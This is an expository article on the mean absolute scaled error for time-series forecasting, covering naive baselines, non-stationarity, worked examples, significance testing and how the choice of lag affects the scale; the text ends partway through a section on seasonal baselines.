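# Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and its behaviour on non-stationary series

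## Forecast errors, naive forecasts and non-stationary series

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) measures forecast accuracy for time series, which are values recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or daily temperatures. It divides the average absolute error of a forecast by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the earlier part of the same series. The naive forecast predicts that each value will equal the one before it. The result has no units, so forecasters use it to compare methods across series as different as electricity demand and exchange rates. The statistician Rob Hyndman and the decision scientist Anne Koehler proposed MASE in 2005. Many series of practical interest are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties, such as the mean or variance, change over time, and this affects how MASE behaves.

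### Origins, horizons and errors

Suppose a shop records its monthly sales for a year, in thousands of units. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 53 | 51 | 55 | 54 | 58 | 56 | 60 | 59 | 62 | 61 | 65 |

A forecaster at the end of September knows the first nine values. These are the *training data*, or in-sample data, and their number is $T = 9$. September is the *forecast origin*, the last time point with a known value. The values for October, November and December form the *holdout*, or out-of-sample data, which the forecaster later uses to judge the forecasts. The *horizon* $h$ is the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast, so the October forecast has $h = 1$ and the December forecast has $h = 3$.

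The plainest forecast from this origin is that every coming month will equal September's 59. This is the *naive forecast*, which repeats the last observed value; other names for it are the no-change, persistence and random-walk forecast. A *forecast error* is the actual value minus the forecast, so the errors here are 3, 2 and 6. That is the sign convention of Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Some textbooks subtract the other way round, as the chapter *Error measures* in an online book on demand forecasting does, but the choice makes no difference once the signs are gone. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) drops the signs and takes the average. For a holdout of $H$ observations,

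$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|Y_{T+h}-\hat{Y}_{T+h}\right|,$$

where $Y$ is the actual value and $\hat{Y}$ the forecast. For the shop it is $(3+2+6)/3 = 3.67$ thousand units.

That calculation made all three forecasts from one *fixed origin*. With a *rolling origin*, the forecaster moves the origin forward and forecasts again. One-step forecasts from September, October and November are 59, 62 and 61, with errors of 3, −1 and 4, so the MAE falls to 2.67. The method and holdout months are the same, but the MAE differs because the rolling-origin forecasts are all made one month ahead, while the fixed-origin forecasts are made one, two and three months ahead.

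A fixed origin yields only one error per horizon for each series. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a sudden jump in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. He recommends repeating the test from successive origins. With 25 observations and a first origin at observation 15, for example, a forecaster can make three-step forecasts from eight origins. The training data may grow with each move, or the forecaster may keep their length constant by dropping the oldest observation. This choice can affect MASE because its denominator is calculated from the training data. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had never formally analysed such choices, which made forecasting studies hard to replicate and compare.

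### Why the size of an error needs a yardstick

MAE is in the units of the data. If the shop counted single units instead of thousands, its MAE would be 3,667, although the forecast would be no worse. An MAE of 10 is about 1% of the level of a series near 1,000 but about ten times the level of a series near 1.

Averaging the MAE over many series makes the problem worse. Suppose one series is near 1,000 with an MAE of 10, and another is near 1 with an MAE of 0.5. The average MAE is 5.25, and nearly all of it comes from the first series, although the second forecast misses by half the level of its series. Halving the error on the second series would only lower the average to 5.125. Comparisons across series therefore need a *scale-free* measure, one that does not change when the units change.

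Percentage errors remove the scale of a series by dividing each error by the series' level. MASE instead scales errors by how much the series moves from one period to the next. If a series near 1,000 moves by only 1 from month to month, an error of 10 is large even though it is only 1% of the level. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) also points out that dividing a series by its mean does not solve the scaling problem when the series has a strong trend, because its level keeps changing.

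### The naive forecast as a benchmark

On some series no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Suppose each value equals the previous one plus a random step, $Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where the steps $\varepsilon_t$ are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. This is a *random walk*. Adding up the steps after the origin gives

$$Y_{T+h} = Y_T + \varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h}.$$

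The past doesn't help predict the steps, and their mean is zero, so the expected value at every horizon is $Y_T$, the naive forecast. The variances of independent steps add, so the forecast error at horizon $h$ has variance $h\sigma^2$, as derived in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025). The typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large four steps ahead as one step ahead.

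Some real series are close to random walks. In *Notes on the random walk model*, Nau (2014) examined 2,669 daily values of the dollar–euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2009. The daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars and an average indistinguishable from zero, and they were not significantly correlated with earlier changes. Nau called the series an almost perfect random walk, apart from changes in its volatility.

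For data with a yearly or weekly pattern, the usual benchmark is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier. In December, the shop's seasonal naive forecast for the coming January is 50, the previous January's value, while the naive forecast is 65. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand forecasting book, the seasonal version is the best possible forecast when $Y_t = Y_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t$, with $m = 12$ for monthly data. The same chapter notes that neither version is ideal for values that scatter around a fixed level. The historical mean is optimal for such values, because the naive forecast carries the last value's random deviation into the future.

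The naive forecast also does well in practice. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 article by Steve Morlidge, who found that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than a forecast of no change. The classic case in economics is a 1983 study of exchange rates by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) recounts that the random walk beat models built on economic variables at horizons of one to twelve months, even though Meese and Rogoff gave those models the actual future values of the variables.

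*4Cast Lab* (2026) compared ten models with a simple benchmark, which was the random walk for about 90% of the series. In forecasts twelve months ahead, the model that cross-validation picked in advance beat the benchmark on 36% of the series. It was significantly better on only 8% and significantly worse on 17%. The best of the ten models, chosen with hindsight, beat the benchmark on 68%. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models therefore came from choosing the winner after the outcomes were known.

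*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested large models pretrained on many series. None beat the no-change forecast in 160 blind comparisons or in another 120 on a holdout. On the holdout, the models' MAE was between 1.011 and 2.04 times that of the no-change forecast. Yet every model reached at least 0.9996 on a score computed from the price level. The no-change forecast scored even higher, because the last known price largely determines any forecast of the next one.

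These results come mostly from finance and economics, where prediction is unusually hard, so they do not show that the naive forecast is always the most accurate. They illustrate why an error figure is hard to interpret on its own. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) argues that a neural network's error on daily stock-index closes tells us nothing about what the network has learned unless it is compared with the error of the persistence forecast. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) observes that machine-learning papers on volatile economic and financial data mostly compare complex models with one another instead.

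### Stationary and non-stationary series

A *stationary* series is one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. *Strong* stationarity requires that any run of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever the run starts. *Weak* stationarity requires a constant mean, a constant finite variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on how far apart they are. Neither implies the other. The course notes *Stationarity* give the example of independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, which are strongly stationary but have no finite variance, so are not weakly stationary. Strong stationarity is more useful for measures built on absolute errors, because it makes the average absolute change from one period to the next constant over time, if that average exists, while weak stationarity guarantees this only for the average squared change.

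The simplest stationary series scatters around a constant, $Y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$. The table below lists the main departures from stationarity and how taking the *first difference*, $Y_t - Y_{t-1}$, affects each.

| Departure | Formula | First difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonality | $Y_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $s_t$ repeats every $m$ periods | Still seasonal; the difference at lag $m$ is stationary |
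| Deterministic trend | $Y_t = \mu + \delta t + \varepsilon_t$ | Stationary, with mean $\delta$ |
| Random walk (unit root) | $Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ | Stationary: it equals $\varepsilon_t$ |
| Level shift | $Y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$ before a date, $\mu + \Delta + \varepsilon_t$ from then on | As for a stationary series, except for one jump of about $\Delta$ |
| Changing variance | $Y_t = \mu + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t$, where $\sigma_t$ varies and $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1 | Still has a changing variance |

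The error of the one-step naive forecast is the first difference of the series, $Y_t - Y_{t-1}$, and the error of the seasonal naive forecast is the seasonal difference, $Y_t - Y_{t-m}$. Whether a naive forecast's past errors are a good guide to its future errors therefore depends on whether these differences are stationary, which they can be even if the series itself is not.

In a random walk whose steps are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the steps have the same distribution throughout, so their average size in the training data is a reliable guide to their size later. But the level's standard deviation around the starting point grows from 10 after 100 steps to 100 after 10,000, so the average of past values is a poor guide to where the series will be. Statisticians call such a series *difference-stationary* because its differences are stationary but its level is not. A stationary series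 also has stationary differences, but its level keeps returning to the same mean.

Trends and random walks are easy to confuse. The shop's sales rose by 9 over the eight steps from January to September, or 1.125 a month. Extending that average rise from September gives forecasts of 60.1, 61.3 and 62.4, with an MAE of 1.58, compared with 3.67 for the naive forecast. But nine observations are too few to tell whether sales follow a straight line with noise around it or a random walk *with drift*, whose steps have a mean above zero. If sales follow a line that the forecaster knows, the error variance is the same at twelve months as at one. Under a random walk with drift, it grows in proportion to the horizon, and subtracting a fitted line does not make the series stationary.

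Statistical tests can't always determine whether a series is stationary. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test takes a random walk as its null hypothesis and, according to *Stationarity*, often fails to reject it even when the data are stationary. The KPSS test takes stationarity as its null hypothesis instead. *Stationarity* recommends running both tests, though the results may still be inconclusive.

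A level shift is one kind of *structural break*, a sudden lasting change in how a series behaves. Sales might scatter around 50 until a competitor closes, and around 80 afterwards. Only one difference between consecutive values contains the jump, but all later values are 30 higher on average. A forecast based on the old average will therefore be too low by about 30 on average until the forecaster updates it.

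Changing variance, or *heteroscedasticity*, is harder to remove because differencing leaves it in place. When Nau used the whole decade of exchange-rate data, his 95% interval for the rate four weeks ahead ran from 1.350 to 1.486. When he used only the data from January 2008 onward, which included the financial crisis, it ran from 1.306 to 1.530. Variance can also change more slowly. The S&P 500 stock index's monthly changes in points grew along with the index between 1950 and 2009, while its percentage changes kept a fairly steady standard deviation of around 4.2%. Taking logarithms before differencing removes most of that growth, but not the bursts of volatility.

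### The origin of MASE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in a 2005 Monash University working paper and published the journal version in 2006. They criticised the accuracy measures used in the M-competition (1982) and the M3-competition (2000), which compared forecasting methods on many series. The main measure in the M-competition was the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual value. The M3-competition's measures included one that divides each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period. Hyndman and Koehler tried these and other measures on three ordinary series: one from the M3-competition, monthly Walt Disney Corporation stock returns, and monthly lubricant sales. The returns and the lubricant sales contained zeros, and the M3 series contained consecutive equal values, for which the naive forecast's error is zero. Division by zero made many of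 the results infinite or undefined. Of the measures they tabulated, only MASE worked on all three series, because it divides by the naive forecast's average error over the whole training period.

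## The definition of MASE and what its values mean

### The formula

To calculate the denominator of MASE, the forecaster takes the difference between each training observation and the one $m$ steps before it, drops the signs and averages. The result is the *scale*:

$$S_m = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|Y_t-Y_{t-m}\right|.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $T$ is the number of training observations, and $m$ is the *lag*. The first $m$ observations have no observation $m$ steps earlier to compare with, which leaves $T-m$ differences. At lag 1, the scale is the MAE of one-step naive forecasts over the training data. At lag 12 on monthly data, it is the MAE of seasonal naive forecasts. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of an online textbook that Hyndman co-wrote, gives both versions. The choice between them can change MASE a great deal, as the next section shows.

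A *scaled error* is a forecast error divided by the scale, and MASE is the average size of the scaled errors over the $H$ holdout observations:

$$q_{T+h} = \frac{Y_{T+h}-\hat{Y}_{T+h}}{S_m}, \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|q_{T+h}\right| = \frac{\text{MAE}}{S_m}.$$

The last equality holds because every error has the same denominator.

The shop's monthly sales from January to September changed by 3, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1 thousand units, ignoring signs. The scale at lag 1 is the mean of these changes, $21/8 = 2.625$ thousand units. The naive forecasts from September had an MAE of 3.67 and therefore a MASE of $3.67/2.625 = 1.40$, which means they missed by an average of 1.4 times the mean monthly change. The forecasts that extended the average monthly rise had an MAE of 1.58 and a MASE of 0.60. Nine months are too few for a scale at lag 12, which needs at least thirteen.

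### A worked example with real data

In a 2006 article for the practitioner journal *Foresight*, Hyndman illustrated MASE with three years of monthly sales of a lubricant. The textbook section *Time series of counts* reprints the series, which came from a consulting project for an oil company.

| Year | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
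| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two years are the training data and the third is the holdout. Of the 23 month-to-month differences in the training data, ten are zero. The others are 2, 2, 1, 1, 11, 11, 2, 2, 6, 3, 3, 7 and 7, which add up to 58. The scale is therefore $58/23 = 2.52$.

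The last training value is 0, so the naive forecast is 0 for all twelve holdout months. It misses by 3 once and by 1 three times, which gives an MAE of $6/12 = 0.5$ and a MASE of $0.5/2.52 = 0.20$. Training sales total 32 over 24 months, so the historical mean forecast is 1.33 every month. Its errors are 1.33 in the eight months without sales, 0.33 in the three months with one sale, and 1.67 in the month with three. Its MAE is $13.33/12 = 1.11$ and its MASE is 0.44, both worse than the naive forecast's.

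The *Foresight* article prints sales for June of the first year as 1, but the textbook has 11. With a 1, the differences add up to 38, the scale is $38/23 = 1.65$, and the MASE is 0.30 for the naive forecast and 0.49 for the mean. But the article reports 0.20 and 0.44, which fit the textbook's data. So the printed 1 is almost certainly a misprint, and all the lubricant figures here use 11.

The misprint also shows how much one unusual month can affect MASE. A spike enters the scale twice, as a rise and then a fall, so June accounts for 22 of the 58 units of movement. Replacing it with an ordinary month raises the naive forecast's MASE by half, although the forecast and the holdout stay the same.

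### Properties

MASE stays the same if a forecaster converts every observation and forecast from $y$ to $a + by$, as when changing temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The constant $a$ cancels from each forecast error, leaving $b(Y_{T+h}-\hat{Y}_{T+h})$, and from each difference in the denominator, leaving $b(Y_t - Y_{t-m})$. The numerator and denominator then share the factor $|b|$, which cancels.

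MASE does not depend on the level of the series, because adding a constant has no effect. If the oil company had sold 1,000 more containers every month, the naive forecast would still have a MASE of 0.20, although its average error would be only about 0.05% of sales. This makes MASE better suited to temperatures, whose zero point is arbitrary, than to budgets, where an error's share of the total may be what matters. The invariance holds only for linear conversions. Taking logarithms changes the relative sizes of errors and past movements, so a MASE computed on logged data is not comparable with one computed on the original data.

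MASE treats over- and under-forecasting alike because it uses absolute errors. A forecast of 2 when sales are 0 adds as much as a forecast of 0 when sales are 2. The best-scoring forecast may still differ from the average outcome. On series with many zeros, such as the lubricant sales, a forecast of zero often scores best, a problem discussed in the section on RMSSE.

MASE does not divide by holdout values, so it is undefined only when its scale is zero. This happens at lag 1 only if all training observations are equal, and at lag 12 only if each year exactly repeats the previous one, though the months within a year can differ.

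A scale slightly above zero is a greater practical danger than a scale of exactly zero. Suppose a product sells one unit in the middle of a 24-month period and none in the other months. The scale is $2/23 \approx 0.087$, so missing by one unit in a later month gives a scaled error of 11.5. If a forecaster averages MASE over many series, a few almost constant ones can dominate the result.

### Why the denominator comes from the training data

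Hyndman and Koehler considered two ways of comparing a method with the naive forecast on the same holdout, and objected to both.

One, which the M3-competition used, is to divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* they point out that such *relative errors* have an undefined mean and infinite variance. The trouble comes from naive errors close to zero. If a naive error $X$ has a probability density of at least $c > 0$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, then

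$$E\left|\frac{1}{X}\right| \;\ge\; 2c\int_0^{\delta}\frac{dx}{x} = \infty.$$

When the two methods' errors are independent and normal with mean zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The average of a sample of such ratios therefore does not converge as the sample grows.

The other way is to divide one method's average error by the other's. This avoids dividing by single errors, but Hyndman and Koehler note that it needs several forecasts on the same series. With only one error per method, the ratio is again a relative error. The documentation of tidymodels, a collection of packages for the programming language R, similarly justifies the original definition by noting that the naive forecast's holdout error may be impossible to calculate over a very short horizon.

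The ratio can be undefined even with several forecasts. Lubricant sales were zero in the first three holdout months, so the naive forecast was exactly right each time. Evaluating just that quarter would mean dividing by zero. The training scale, by contrast, averages 23 differences and is available before the holdout begins. A forecaster can also use it to scale a single error.

According to *Error measures*, many people nevertheless divide by the naive forecast's holdout error and call the result MASE. The chapter describes this as a defensible measure, but not MASE as the literature defines it. The two measures can differ widely, so a published MASE is hard to interpret unless its authors state which denominator they used.

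MASE's denominator is computed from the training data. If the series' movements are larger or smaller in the holdout than in the training data, the denominator no longer reflects how hard the forecasting task was.

### What a value of 1 means

Software documentation often treats a MASE of 1 as the threshold between forecasts that are better and worse than the naive forecast. The page for mlr3forecast, another R package, states that values below 1 indicate a forecast better than the naive baseline. *Expected MASE*, a page in SAP's business-software documentation, states that a value above 1 indicates a model worse than the naive one.

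A MASE below 1 means that the method's average error on the holdout is smaller than the naive forecast's average error *on the training data*. The textbook and the 2006 paper both word it this way. Hyndman and Koehler explain that a value of 2 means the holdout errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training data. The naive forecast scores exactly 1 only on the training data, because its average error there is the scale.

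How it scores on the holdout is a separate matter. Write $\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}$ for its holdout MAE, and suppose this is not zero. Then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{S_1} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}\times\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}{S_1}.$$

The ratio $\text{MAE}/\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}$ is below 1 exactly when the method beats the naive forecast on the holdout. The ratio $\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}/S_1$ is the naive forecast's own MASE. A method therefore beats the naive forecast when its MASE is lower than the naive forecast's, whether or not either is below 1.

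The common reading is wrong for the lubricant series. The historical mean scored 0.44, well below 1, yet its holdout error was more than twice that of the naive forecast, which scored 0.20. Both scores are low because no month in the third year had more than three sales, while the training years had months with 6, 7 and 11.

In the textbook's stock-market example, the common reading of MASE is wrong in the opposite direction. The example uses 250 daily values of the Dow Jones index to forecast the next 42 days. The *drift method*, which extends the average past change in a straight line, had an MAE of 45.7 points and a MASE of 2.79. It was more accurate than the naive forecast, which had an MAE of 54.4 and a MASE of 3.32, but by the common reading its MASE would mean it was much less accurate.

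| Series | Method | Its MASE | Naive forecast's MASE | Its MAE divided by the naive forecast's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lubricant sales | Historical mean | 0.44 | 0.20 | 2.22 |
| Dow Jones index | Drift | 2.79 | 3.32 | 0.84 |

The Dow Jones scores are high largely because the forecasts reach up to 42 days ahead, while the scale measures movements over one day. This is common in practice. *Error measures* cites a 2011 study by George Athanasopoulos and colleagues in which competitive methods had MASE values of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data, and it gives multi-step forecasting as a reason good methods can score above 1.

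Even for one-step forecasts, a MASE above or below 1 may not show whether a method beat the naive forecast in the holdout. Suppose a series moved by 2 a month on average in the training data and moves by 5 a month in the holdout. A method whose one-step forecasts miss by 4 has a MASE of 2 but beats the naive forecast, which misses by 5. If the holdout movements average 1 instead, a method that misses by 1.5 has a MASE of 0.75 but does worse than the naive forecast, which misses by 1 on average.

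The common reading is roughly right when the forecasts are one step ahead, the series' differences are stationary and the holdout is long. The naive forecast's average holdout error should then be close to the scale, so its MASE should be close to 1. Otherwise, the forecaster can report the naive forecast's MASE next to the method's, as the textbook does in its tables.

### MASE and MAE on a single series

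On one series with one forecast origin, the scale is the same for every method. If method A has a smaller MAE than method B, its MASE is smaller by the same percentage. The textbook's results for quarterly Australian beer production illustrate this. The training data ended in 2007, and the holdout began in 2008.

| Method | MAE (megalitres) | MASE | MAE divided by MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
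| Historical mean | 34.8 | 2.44 | 14.3 |
| Naive | 57.4 | 4.01 | 14.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 13.4 | 0.94 | 14.3 |

The last column divides the MAE by the MASE to recover the scale, which here is the average absolute change from the same quarter a year earlier. The same division gives 16.4 points for all three methods the textbook tried on the Dow Jones index. Using a different lag would multiply every MASE for a series by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods would not change.

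On a single series, MASE therefore ranks methods in the same order as MAE and only expresses the result in a more interpretable unit. The choice of scale can affect rankings when the forecaster averages over several series, because a series with a small scale gets more weight per unit of error.

The same thing can happen on one series if the forecaster moves the origin and recalculates the scale each time. For example, the scale might be 1 at one origin and 4 at a later one, after a volatile period.

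| | Error at first origin | Error at second origin | MAE | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 1 | 4 | | |
| Method A | 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.31 |

Method B has the lower MAE, but method A has the lower MASE, because dividing by 4 shrinks B's advantage at the second origin. The numbers are deliberately extreme. With a long training period, one more observation barely changes the scale, so MAE and MASE will usually rank the methods the same way.

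### Testing whether a difference in accuracy is due to chance

One method almost always has a lower MASE than another, if only by luck. The usual check is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each period $t$ in the holdout, the forecaster calculates a loss for each method, such as the absolute error, and takes the difference $d_t = l_{1,t} - l_{2,t}$. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error:

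$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}_{\bar{d}}}.$$

If the methods are equally accurate and certain conditions hold, this statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time.

On one series with a fixed scale, testing a difference in MASE is the same as testing a difference in MAE. Suppose a forecaster has 100 one-step forecasts from each method. The absolute errors differ by 0.5 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 and are uncorrelated over time. The standard error is $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, so the test statistic is 2.5, and the forecaster rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. Dividing every error by a scale of 2.5 reduces the average difference to 0.2 and the standard error to 0.08, so the statistic is still 2.5.

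In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) argued for MASE on the grounds that it suits the Diebold-Mariano test. Franses disputed Diebold and Mariano's claim that the test works for any loss function, because its normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which here needs losses with a finite mean and variance. Absolute errors normally meet this condition, and so do scaled absolute errors, since dividing by a constant keeps the mean and variance finite. Squared errors also qualify. Franses argued that three other losses do not: the absolute percentage error, its "symmetric" variant, which divides by the sum of actual value and forecast, and the error relative to that of a random walk.

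He checked the argument by simulation. He generated 2,000 observations from

$$y_t = 5x_{1,t} + 5x_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a small normal error. One forecasting model used only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$, so neither had an advantage. Franses estimated both on the first 1,000 observations, then forecast one step ahead through the remaining 1,000, updating the estimates each time and giving each model the true next value of its variable. He repeated this 10,000 times for each of the six losses. In one design both variables had mean 0; in the other the means were 10 and −10. For squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors, the test statistic followed a standard normal distribution in both designs. For the other three losses its distribution came nowhere near normal and changed from one design to the other.

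Both simulation designs are unfavourable to percentage errors because the series is centred on zero ($5 \times 10$ and $5 \times (-10)$ cancel), so many actual values are tiny. A series of sales that never fell below 500 would not produce infinite percentage errors, and the test might work well on it. The objection to relative errors is more general, because the change from one period to the next can be close to zero at any level of the series.

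Franses's simulated series are also stationary, with the same relationship between the variables throughout. Besides losses with finite variance, the test needs a loss difference $d_t$ that is stable enough over time. Diebold and Mariano assumed that $d_t$ has a constant mean and that its correlation over time fades quickly. This can hold even when the series being forecast is non-stationary. For example, two good one-step methods on a random walk may both have stationary errors. But if one method always forecasts the same number, its errors grow as the series moves away from that number, and so does the loss difference. Dividing by the scale does not remove this growth, because the scale is constant.

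Even when the loss difference $d_t$ is stationary, the errors of successive forecasts several steps ahead can be correlated. On a random walk, for example, the errors of two successive four-step naive forecasts share three of their four random steps. The standard error therefore has to include the *autocovariances*, the covariances between $d_t$ and its own earlier values.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, worked out how tests of equal accuracy go wrong when the mean of the loss difference changes. A change in volatility is enough to change that mean. Suppose two methods have normal errors with standard deviations of 2 and 3 in quiet times, and 4 and 6 in turbulent times. The mean absolute value of a normal error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the mean loss difference doubles from 0.8 to 1.6,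 although the first method's mean absolute error is always a third lower than the second's.

The damage occurs in the standard error. Imagine that method A is better by 1 unit on average for 50 months and worse by 1 unit for the next 50, with independent noise of variance 4 around those means. Over the whole period the methods are equally accurate, and the true standard error of the average difference is $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$. The usual estimator subtracts the overall average, which is about zero, and so treats the long runs of +1 and −1 as correlated noise. They add 1 to the variance and between 0.88 and 0.97 to each of the first four autocovariances. If the forecaster includes four lags with the common weights 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated variance is

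$$4 + 1 + 2(0.8\times0.97 + 0.6\times0.94 + 0.4\times0.91 + 0.2\times0.88) \approx 8.8,$$

and the standard error is about 0.30 instead of 0.2.

Forecasters normally include more lags in larger samples, so the problem gets worse as data accumulate. Harvey and colleagues proved that the estimated variance grows without limit and that, in large samples, the standard test almost never rejects when the two methods are equally accurate on average. The inflated standard error also makes real differences in accuracy harder to detect.

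Their remedy is to subtract a local average of the loss differences, which follows the changing mean, before estimating the variance. In large samples, the modified test has the correct false-alarm rate whether the mean is constant or changing. A rejection then means that one method was better on average over that holdout, though possibly not in every part of it. Another period could produce a different winner.

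Scaling can change the outcome of a test if the scale varies over time. Harvey and colleagues discuss a 2020 working paper by Stefan Richter and Ekaterina Smetanina that divides each period's expected loss difference by its standard deviation before averaging. Suppose method A is better by 1 unit in a quiet half of the holdout, when the standard deviation is 1, and worse by 1 unit in a turbulent half, when it is 4. The plain average is zero, but the scaled average is $(1 - 0.25)/2 = 0.375$ in favour of A. Recalculating the MASE denominator at every origin also gives errors in turbulent times less weight, so the test no longer has the same hypothesis as with MAE.

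## How the choice of naive baseline changes the value

### The scale as a function of the lag

On most series the scale $S_m$ differs from one lag to another, so the same forecast gets a different MASE depending on the lag the forecaster picks. The effect is easiest to work out for an *autoregressive series of order one*, or AR(1), in which each deviation from the mean $\mu$ is a multiple $\phi$ of the previous deviation plus an independent normal shock:

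$$Y_t - \mu = \phi\,(Y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

For $\phi$ between −1 and 1, the series can be stationary. At $\phi = 0.9$ it drifts away from its mean and takes many periods to come back. At $\phi = 0$ it is pure noise, and at negative $\phi$ it tends to jump back and forth across the mean.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the series itself, not of the shocks. Two values $m$ steps apart have correlation $\phi^m$, so

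$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_t-Y_{t-m}) = \sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\phi^m\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\phi^m).$$

The difference is normal with mean zero, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. The expected scale is therefore

$$E[S_m] = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{2(1-\phi^m)}.$$

With $\phi = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$, the scale at lag 1 is $0.80 \times 0.447 = 0.36$. At lag 12, $\phi^{12}$ is 0.28 and the scale is $0.80 \times 1.198 = 0.96$. Any forecast of this series therefore has a MASE about 2.7 times higher with the lag-1 scale than with the lag-12 scale.

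The table applies the formula to one forecast, the mean of the series. This forecast has a mean absolute error of 0.80 whatever $\phi$ is, and no forecast does better at long enough horizons.

| $\phi$ | Scale at lag 1 | Scale at lag 12 | MASE of the mean at lag 1 | MASE of the mean at lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
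| 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| −0.9 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

At lag 1, the mean scores above 1 whenever $\phi$ is greater than 0.5, even at horizons where it is the best forecast available.

When $\phi$ is negative, the naive forecast is poor. At $\phi = -0.9$, a value 1 above the mean is followed on average by a value 0.9 below it, but the naive forecast predicts 1 above again. A shop that stocks up heavily one week and orders little the next might produce such a series. The naive forecast's large errors inflate the lag-1 scale, which makes every method look better than it is. Forecasting the mean gives a MASE of 0.51 without using any recent data.

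The best possible one-step forecast multiplies the last deviation by $\phi$. Its errors have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$, so its MASE at lag 1 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi^2}{2(1-\phi)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{2}}.$$

For a stationary Gaussian AR(1) series with coefficient $\phi$, the lowest long-run one-step MASE, scaled by the last-value naive forecast, is $\sqrt{(1+\phi)/2}$. This is 0.97 at $\phi = 0.9$ and 0.22 at $\phi = -0.9$, so a long-run MASE of 0.5 is unattainable on the first series and mediocre on the second.

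Forecasts that reach several steps ahead tend to score high when scaled at lag 1, as they did on the Dow Jones index, so Hewamalage and colleagues warn against comparing scores for different horizons. They suggest calculating the naive error in the training data over the same horizons as the forecasts, though they concede that this may be complicated to implement and harder to interpret. On the series with $\phi = 0.9$, naive forecasts made one to twelve steps ahead have a mean absolute error of 0.75. They score 2.09 with the scale at lag 1, 0.78 with the scale at lag 12, and 1 with the average of the scales at lags 1 to 12.

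### Seasonal and non-seasonal baselines

Suppose a monthly series follows a sine wave with an amplitude of 10 and a period of 12, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. At lag 12 the wave cancels, so each difference contains only two noise terms and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The scale is therefore $0.80 \times 1.41 = 1.13$.

At lag 1, the scale comes mostly from the wave, which rises by 20 and falls by 20 every year, an average absolute change of $40/12 = 3.33$ a month. The noise raises the scale slightly, to 3.42.

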